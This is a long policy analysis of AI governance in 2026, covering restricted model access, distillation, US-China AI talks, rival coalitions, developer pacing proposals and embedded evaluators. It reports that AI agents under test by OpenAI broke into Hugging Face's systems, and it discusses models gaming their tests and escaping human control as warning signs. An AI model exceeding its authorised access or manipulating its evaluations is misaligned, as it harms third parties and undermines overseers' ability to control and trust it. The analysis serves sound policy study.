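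Much of the spending that commentators link to the order began before it. Kerry cites 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries for "sovereign AI" (AI under a country's own control). He published that count on the day Fable 5 returned, too soon for it to measure a response. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) mentions programmes worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the EU announced one of them, InvestAI, in February 2025. Another, France's PROQCIMA, dates from 2024 and pays for quantum computers.

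The French developer Mistral (2026) announced new computing capacity in Europe over the summer, some of it through a larger partnership with the American company Microsoft. But Europe is still far behind. Investors valued Mistral at nearly €12 billion in September 2025 and Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026. While the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments also joined Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains.

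These are all announcements or agreements, not measured changes such as a rise in the share of European companies' AI spending that goes to European models, or new data centres in operation. Few such changes could have appeared by December, so we can't yet tell from events since June whether the order pushed allies away. Those events do show that Washington can withdraw a model from its allies within hours, and that they had no substitute ready.

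### Copies and substitutes

A user whom a developer refuses can look for a copy of the model or for a different one.

Developers can copy a restricted model's capabilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic already barred customers in China, so by its own account the developers had evaded the ban.

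*Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, considers it almost certain that distillation helped Chinese laboratories close much of the gap with American models. How much it helped is hard to estimate because these laboratories also have good engineers and their own methods. Fable 5 slowed its responses when it detected attempts to train a "student" model. Its other safeguards also help, since nobody can copy an answer the model refuses to give. But a copier could still acquire general programming skill, and Mythos's hacking ability grew out of that skill.

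Limiting a model to vetted partners should therefore slow distillation more than an ownership rule does, because there are fewer accounts to watch. But the developer gives up most of its sales. Anthropic's two versions are a compromise between slowing distillation and keeping sales.

Users who lose access to a model can switch to open-weight models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, wrote that cheaper Chinese models would probably benefit from the cutoff, since no government can switch off a model that a company runs on its own computers. Chinese models were already popular. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in the year to August 2025, while American companies accounted for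 about 16 percent.

Those figures predate the June order by almost a year, so they can't show that it drove anyone to Chinese models. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because an automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a cloud company may download it once and serve a million customers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese competitors gained ground during the ban. Comparing downloads before and after the ban would test this, but any increase would be hard to attribute to the ban because Moonshot released Kimi K3 two weeks after it ended.

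These substitutes may be good enough for ordinary work, but the British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest they were not yet equivalent in the skills that worried Washington. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. The six-month mark has just passed. If the forecast is about right, restricting access to Mythos gave defenders up to a year, and the value of the restriction depends on how many flaws they repaired in that time.

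### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

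They told the US government first, and it briefed Britain. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that the British cybersecurity agency considers the discovery new and valid and says it concerns algorithms now in use. Britain couldn't get permission to use an American model in June, but in December it received one of the most sensitive results such models have produced. The public doesn't know which algorithms are affected, nor do governments, banks or software makers that haven't been briefed.

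Those left out can still partly protect themselves. The companies say that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Anyone can switch to those standards without knowing what is wrong with the old methods. But outsiders can't judge which systems to replace first, or whether messages that an enemy has already recorded are at risk.

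Secrecy also has to last long enough for people to switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses and have brought forward their own switch, but they aim to finish only in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small governments will probably take much longer.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, doubts that anyone can rely on secrecy for that long. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team. The companies announced no pause, but they restricted access to the findings and are adding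 safeguards to keep their models from helping others develop new attacks.

The announcement supports Goldwasser. Two competing companies separately found weaknesses, though not necessarily the same ones, so luck is a less likely explanation. Chinese developers are about four to nine months behind the best public American models. If skill at this kind of mathematics rises with general ability, one of them could find something similar during 2027, or somewhat later because the models that made these discoveries were ahead of the public ones. Closing an account can't stop someone else from working out the same mathematics. An intelligence service that did so would have a strong reason not to disclose it, so a long silence would not prove that nobody else had found the weaknesses.

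## Rival AI coalitions, and talks between the United States and China

If Chinese developers are likely to make the same dangerous discoveries within months, Western governments have a reason to talk to Beijing before that happens. They have disagreed about whether to include China since 2023, when Britain had to decide whom to invite to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.

### The invitation to Bletchley

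Britain first suggested it would invite only "like-minded" governments. It then prepared to let China attend in some form, although the United States, the European Union and Japan objected, according to Air Street Press, an investment firm's blog.

Supporters of inviting China argued that the dangers of AI would cross borders. Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute added that China had regulated AI earlier than Britain or the United States, so others could learn from it. Participants in a workshop at the Centre for the Governance of AI thought that the summit might be the only chance to involve China, and that China would be more likely to accept arrangements it had helped create.

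Air Street Press opposed the invitation. It argued that China's AI rules mainly protect the ruling party, for example by banning generated content that incites subversion. It also expected China to manipulate any new institution, citing the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where China had made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted. The blog advised democracies to first agree among themselves on what they wanted to govern. These are good reasons to distrust Chinese promises, but weaker reasons to exclude China. The blog itself reports that democracies had blocked many of China's efforts to change international standards, which suggests that they can defend an institution that includes China.

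An article published by Project Syndicate said that an agreement without China would have little effect, but that the summit could not discuss governments' use of AI to watch their own citizens if China attended.

China attended the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The declaration recognises that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, Britain met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to agree on government testing of new models. The declaration mentions human rights and privacy but leaves out state surveillance, as the article had predicted. However, Britain had planned the summit around the dangers of frontier models from the start, so surveillance might have been left out anyway.

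The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review whose advisory panel includes a Chinese expert. In May 2026 a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing cited this review to argue that managing AI's risks had become a global issue, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The invitation produced this small result but did not secure China a permanent place. China was absent from the Seoul Declaration six months later, and from the network of government AI safety institutes that began work in November 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls China's absence from the network unfortunate.

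### Two coalitions

By the summer of 2026 the United States and China were each recruiting other countries into rival AI coalitions. The table uses figures from The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* and some members' names from Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI*.

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organisation |
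|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Launched | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Founders | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel | 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Serbia |
| Signatories by mid-August 2026 | 25 | 38 |
| Purpose | Securing the supply chains for AI | Cooperation on AI, with open models and training for poorer countries |

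At the founding of the Chinese organisation, Xi Jinping argued that no single country should monopolise AI. According to state media, China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places. It can also offer popular open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's open models had 418 million in 2026.

The two groups compete over who supplies AI and who helps shape its rules, but neither is known to limit the AI that its members may build.

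Adan warned in 2023 that countries left out of Western talks might turn to a Chinese forum, and one now exists. Its membership is only weak evidence that exclusion drove countries to join, because Russia, Belarus and Cuba were already close to Beijing. Brazil's decision to join is more informative.

The US State Department drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed another American text, the AI Opportunity Statement, in June. The draft asks them to choose between AI coalitions, warns against "duplicative initiatives" and adds that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It doesn't name China or its organisation, and the department had not sent it by mid-August.

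Il Foglio reported that Kazakhstan was then the only country in both coalitions, so the letter would have broken few ties and was probably meant to prevent new ones. Italy, a member of Pax Silica, had sent the head of its digital agency to the Shanghai conference, where he said he fully agreed with Xi that AI must serve the common good.

US policy gives countries a reason to hedge. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica and Brazil helped to found the Chinese organisation, but the November chip rule restricts sales to both alike. If membership of Pax Silica doesn't secure a country's supply of chips, threatening to expel that country is less effective.

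### States in between

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies three countries with close ties to both powers.

South Korea is delaying a choice between the United States and China. In 2024 it sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China, but it depends on the United States for defence. When the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China, South Korea negotiated temporary waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust, but in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw them.

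Singapore cooperates with each power on selected subjects and offers audits and certificates that companies from different countries can use. India tries to change the focus of the discussion. When it hosted the G20 in 2023, it shifted attention from security towards development, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

Tran argues that such states could become more important because Washington and Beijing can't verify each other's claims about AI. A country trusted by both might certify that a developer had tested a model properly. This is plausible for testing procedures but much less so for ruling out secret training, because an auditor from Singapore, for example, would need access to Chinese and American data centres that the two governments have not granted each other.

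The study covers three countries chosen because they seemed to have influence, and Tran doesn't claim to prove what caused that influence. South Korea and Singapore had also joined the American coalition by the end of 2025, which suggests that a country can formally take one side while still trading with both.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations, in which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants. The difficulty may have been who led the Chinese delegation.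 Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the foreign ministry's North American department was in charge, and that China used the meeting to protest against American chip controls.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

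China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two governments would begin a dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

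Bessent's aim resembles the superpowers' cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons. But China publishes the weights of nearly all its leading models, so the aim would require it to restrict the kind of release on which its AI diplomacy depends. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat any pressure to stop these releases as an attempt to hold back its industry.

On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). At the White House the same day, Xi urged safeguards for AI, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

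Two days later, both governments published statements. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the American fact sheet doesn't define an incident. The fact sheet calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

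Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same trip, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

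The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first, broader version would require a person to take part whenever a drone selects a target, while the second would let the drone choose targets once a commander had ordered the operation. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

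| Meeting | In a government's official statement | Known from officials' remarks or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| May | China announced a dialogue on AI | The aim of keeping models from non-state actors |
| September | Both announced a dialogue and an incident channel | An American proposal for alerts about incidents that threaten national security |
| November | No text setting out either understanding | "Minimum guardrails", and humans in military decisions |

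The talks covered more ambitious subjects between September and November, but with weaker evidence of agreement. A spoken understanding can still influence behaviour, but if it fails, the two governments may disagree about what they promised.

### What the incident channel could do

Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed five results for the talks in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026): an emergency line for AI, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on slowing AI development, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint presidential statement about losing control of it. The governments agreed to the emergency line. They also agreed to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits in general, but did not commit to discussing a slowdown.

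The channel could still prevent a government from mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns of this danger, according to a summary by AI Safety China. The concern is realistic, because OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

Suppose an American company's agents entered a Chinese power company's network in the same way. Officials in Washington could call Beijing, explain the accident and help stop the agents. But a government that had ordered an attack could make the same call. Beijing would have more reason to believe Washington if it also received the agents' activity records, which the developer might want to keep secret. The two governments would have to decide in advance what to share, which requires agreeing on what counts as an incident.

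### Wider forums

The United Nations includes the United States, China and almost every other country. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can impose rules. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to develop a framework for managing AI's risks by late 2027, with independent oversight. His call is closer to Ryan's proposal for UN talks on verification than anything the United States or China has offered.

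Smaller groups have gone ahead without the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta also did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common risk limits. Critics of inclusion expect a small group of willing members to agree on stricter rules, but this one did not. This may be partly because the signatories included companies that sell frontier models.

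Britain wants to include both rivals again. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Burnham's speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it decides by consensus, and Stan reports that Washington has asked it not to govern AI. A compact that the United States would sign might therefore resemble the Paris Call.

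### Whether a pact needs trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, thinks the United States and China can make an agreement without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests that they set aside their disputes about surveillance, censorship and military use. Neither would gain from an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. They could agree on warning signs in advance and slow specified kinds of development when those signs appear. Inspection could be imperfect, as long as the chance of being caught and the consequences were great enough to deter cheating.

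The Center for American Progress makes a similar case from the Chinese Communist Party's point of view. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the party's rule, and the party probably worries more about a rushed American model than about one from a Chinese company it can control. So Beijing would want American safety rules for its own protection.

The hardest part of Wagman's plan is noticing the warning signs. She suggests watching for sudden growth in compute, automation of AI research, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, rising skill in biology or hacking, and a loss of human insight into what the systems are doing. Outsiders can partly track compute, but they can learn about the rest only from the developer or from inspectors inside it. Wagman accepts that evaluators chosen by an American company would not satisfy the Chinese government. Her plan relies on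 verification instead of trust, but the two governments have not agreed on any verification measures.

MacCarthy and Schonander would start by having each government describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and adopt whatever it found useful, without asking for anything in return. They cite the 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries already wanted this, so they had to negotiate only when and how to say so. This approach is safe and might spread good methods, but it can't make a government give up something it wants, as slowing AI development would require. In September Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

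### Whether chip controls undercut the talks

The United States offers China a dialogue while restricting Chinese access to chips and models. It tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Anthropic included no Chinese organisation in Project Glasswing, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chip controls out of the safety talks. They would not offer chips in exchange for limits on open models, or use the talks to slow China down. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls but thinks the two countries could still cooperate on safety. Bessent likewise said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding about military decisions.

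Chinese experts doubt that the two can be separated so neatly. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment systems that the United States had designed alone. Before the September summit, a post by China's state broadcaster made talks conditional on Washington distinguishing real security threats from ordinary competition and showing that any rules bound its own companies. The Center for American Progress replies that the second condition is mostly met, because the US government has already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but not releases of Chinese open-weight models.

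The first condition is harder to meet, because the chip controls serve both security and competition. Chinese officials therefore have reason to suspect that an American proposal to limit dangerous training is another attempt to preserve the American lead. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments bring their policies closer to their stated aims.

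The events of 2026 support a limited version of each argument. Xi met Trump despite the new chip rule, so the controls are compatible with talks. But nothing the two governments have announced requires either of them to change how it develops AI, and such modest promises could hold even if relations were very hostile. It is also unclear how much the controls are to blame for the lack of firmer limits, since Trump opposes strong regulation of AI for his own reasons and might have refused such limits even if China could buy every chip it wanted.

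Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Defining what counts as an incident would be a useful next step, because neither country would have to give up any part of its AI programme, and the attempt would show whether their officials can agree on a text while the chip dispute continues.

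## Agreements among developers, and the part of civil society

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised to change how its companies develop AI, but the companies could agree among themselves to slow down. Several company leaders said in 2026 that they wanted to. By early December, some companies had admitted outside evaluators and published figures they used to keep secret, but they had not agreed on a common limit.

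### A pause nobody took, and promises that companies police themselves

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support the letter, and he launched a new AI company, xAI, that July. In May 2023 the heads of all the major AI companies signed a different statement, which warned of extinction but didn't call for restrictions.

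The Seoul commitments of May 2024 required more, including published limits on risk. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, as did two more American companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign, although DeepSeek and Alibaba were among seventeen companies that signed separate Chinese commitments in December 2024. In 2025 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies of the kind promised at Seoul, none of them Chinese.

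Each company also decides for itself whether it has crossed its own limit. OpenAI's policy requires a pause in development if a model reaches a level of danger it calls "critical". When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts thought the models might have reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI did not confirm whether they had.

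The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, making six members, all American. The forum publishes guidance on testing models, has helped fund safety research, and lets members warn each other about threats and weaknesses. This work is useful, but it doesn't limit what any member may train.

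### From the July letter to the November plans

The main worry in 2026 was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In June Anthropic reported that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its software, and warned that the world had no tools for deliberately controlling the pace of this process. It also offered to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, but this committed Anthropic to little while nobody could verify a slowdown.

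On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but none could risk going first.

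Some developers slowed down a little on their own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training to improve safety. In early September Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.

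Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he thinks a year or two gained now could greatly reduce those dangers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk responded favourably, and Axios reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

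On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord doesn't mention slowing AI development.

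*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a federal law that builds on the testing rules Amodei proposed in June. Developers would also have to assess risks and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

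| | Done by early December 2026 | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Slower training | OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some training for a time | A joint slowdown, or a compulsory wait between generations |
| Common limits | Both companies published the data that could serve as a yardstick | Any actual limit |
| Outside checks | Both companies admitted evaluators | A legal duty on every frontier developer to do so |
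| Federal law | Members of the House introduced a bill on oversight of frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, in July | Amodei's waiting period and power to block training |

### A limit measured in perplexity

Pachocki proposed common limits in late November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would stop at each limit until they could show adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

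OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text by giving a probability to each possible next word, or fragment of a word. If it gives the word that actually follows a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so models that predict better have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words.

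Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it would make a poor limit on its own. It misses much of what makes models capable, because they learn to write code and solve scientific problems largely after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. A cap on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their skill at hacking. Developers could also game the measure.

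These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but the obvious alternative, counting training operations, also has a serious fault. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a legal threshold at that level, which Belfield described as the emerging standard, would have missed them. Perplexity at least falls when a developer finds a better pretraining method, even though the number of operations doesn't change.

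Publishing the figures before anyone has agreed on a limit could show the leading developer that a rival is close behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see this takes fewer precautions.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki and Kaplan can agree on a measure between themselves, but a government will probably have to settle these questions.

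### Competition law, holdouts and open models

Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay better products looks like one. Good intentions are a weak defence. When an American engineers' society argued that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Courts have reason to be suspicious, since competitors can also agree to delay something the public needs. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of jointly holding back pollution controls.

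Companies may lawfully petition the government together, so the July letter was legally much safer than a joint slowdown would have been. They can also share safety research, or each adopt a limit independently, which is how Pachocki framed his proposal. But if each company adopts a limit only because the others have promised to, a court might still find that they made an agreement. A law that imposed the same limit on all of them would avoid this problem. The White House accord can't avoid it, because only Congress can exempt companies from the Sherman Act.

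A law would still leave foreign holdouts. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, a 90-day wait would use up between a third and three-quarters of the American lead of four to nine months. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly by distilling American models, which would also arrive later. Amodei proposes keeping the chip controls, which he expects to preserve enough of a lead to allow reasonable precautions.

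Developers of open-weight models are harder to include. An evaluator can examine such a model before its release but can't track what thousands of users do to it afterwards. Slowing frontier development would also give free models time to catch up with commercial ones. The signatories' employers had praised openness days before the July letter, according to The Next Web, and the letter's request doesn't mention open models. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated banning open models, although it does want a crackdown on distillation.

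### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who had taken the government's side against Anthropic in June, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, does want regulation, but he doesn't think Amodei should design it. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow.

The charge has some economic basis. A joint slowdown would let every leading company spend less on its next model while it kept selling the current one, and a start-up hoping to win customers with a better model would lose its chance.

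Amodei's defenders can point out that his plan omits what an industry writing its own rules usually asks for, which is a single weak federal law that overrides the states and protects companies from lawsuits. In the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal law to be mostly a floor that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not shield a company from liability. An article in Lawfare notes that he has also argued for lighter rules for smaller developers. These terms would burden Anthropic, which makes simple self-interest a less convincing explanation for the plan. But any leading company would still gain an advantage from a slower race, so somebody other than the leading companies would have to set the limits.

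### A seat in the room

More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in October 2023 that the Bletchley summit was a closed event dominated by large technology companies. They wanted to discuss harms that AI was already causing, such as unfair decisions about jobs and benefits. Critics had made similar complaints about the biologists who met at Asilomar. The Paris summit of February 2025 invited far more groups, but this did not give them more influence over what the companies built. Its declaration set no limits on developers, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

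Evaluators have since got much closer to the decisions. In October 2026 six METR employees began working inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can make them remove sensitive details. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

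METR has already used its freedom to disagree. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable during a race, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

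SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks trust in METR as a check on Anthropic is misplaced. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors act for a regulator that can punish the bank. Amodei's proposed law would at least stop a company from dismissing the evaluators.

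In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but AI evaluators are still working out what their rules should be, and that will be harder if other researchers can't see the evidence.

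| | Seat | Power over training or release |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access like an employee's, and a right to publish with some details removed | None |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Access within an agreed scope, and a similar right to publish | None |
| Board committee under the White House accord | Reports from the company's teams and auditors | Can have faults corrected, but belongs to the company |
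| Federal government | Early access to some models | Made Anthropic withdraw two models in June |

### Legislators, campaigners and the public

State legislators, unlike evaluators, can pass laws. California's law of 2025 makes large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million, but doesn't let the state stop a release. On 3 September 2026, five sponsors of such laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to go further by voluntarily negotiating a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. But their statement can't protect the companies from federal competition law, so even a voluntary agreement may require Congress to act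 first.

Campaigners want more than pacing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, over 50,000 people signed. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, but no leader of an AI company had signed by the end of that month. The company leaders who signed the July 2026 letter asked for the means to slow down, which leaves them free to decide later whether to do so.

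Polls suggest that many Americans would support a slowdown, though the numbers depend on the question. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 51 percent supported a pause on AI research and 25 percent opposed it. YouGov polls from the same spring, with different wording, found support of 58 to 61 percent.

In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first, and few respondents would say they wanted unsafe AI. None of these results shows how many people would accept a slowdown if it delayed new medicines or let Chinese developers catch up. A poll that mentioned those drawbacks would better indicate how long public support might last.
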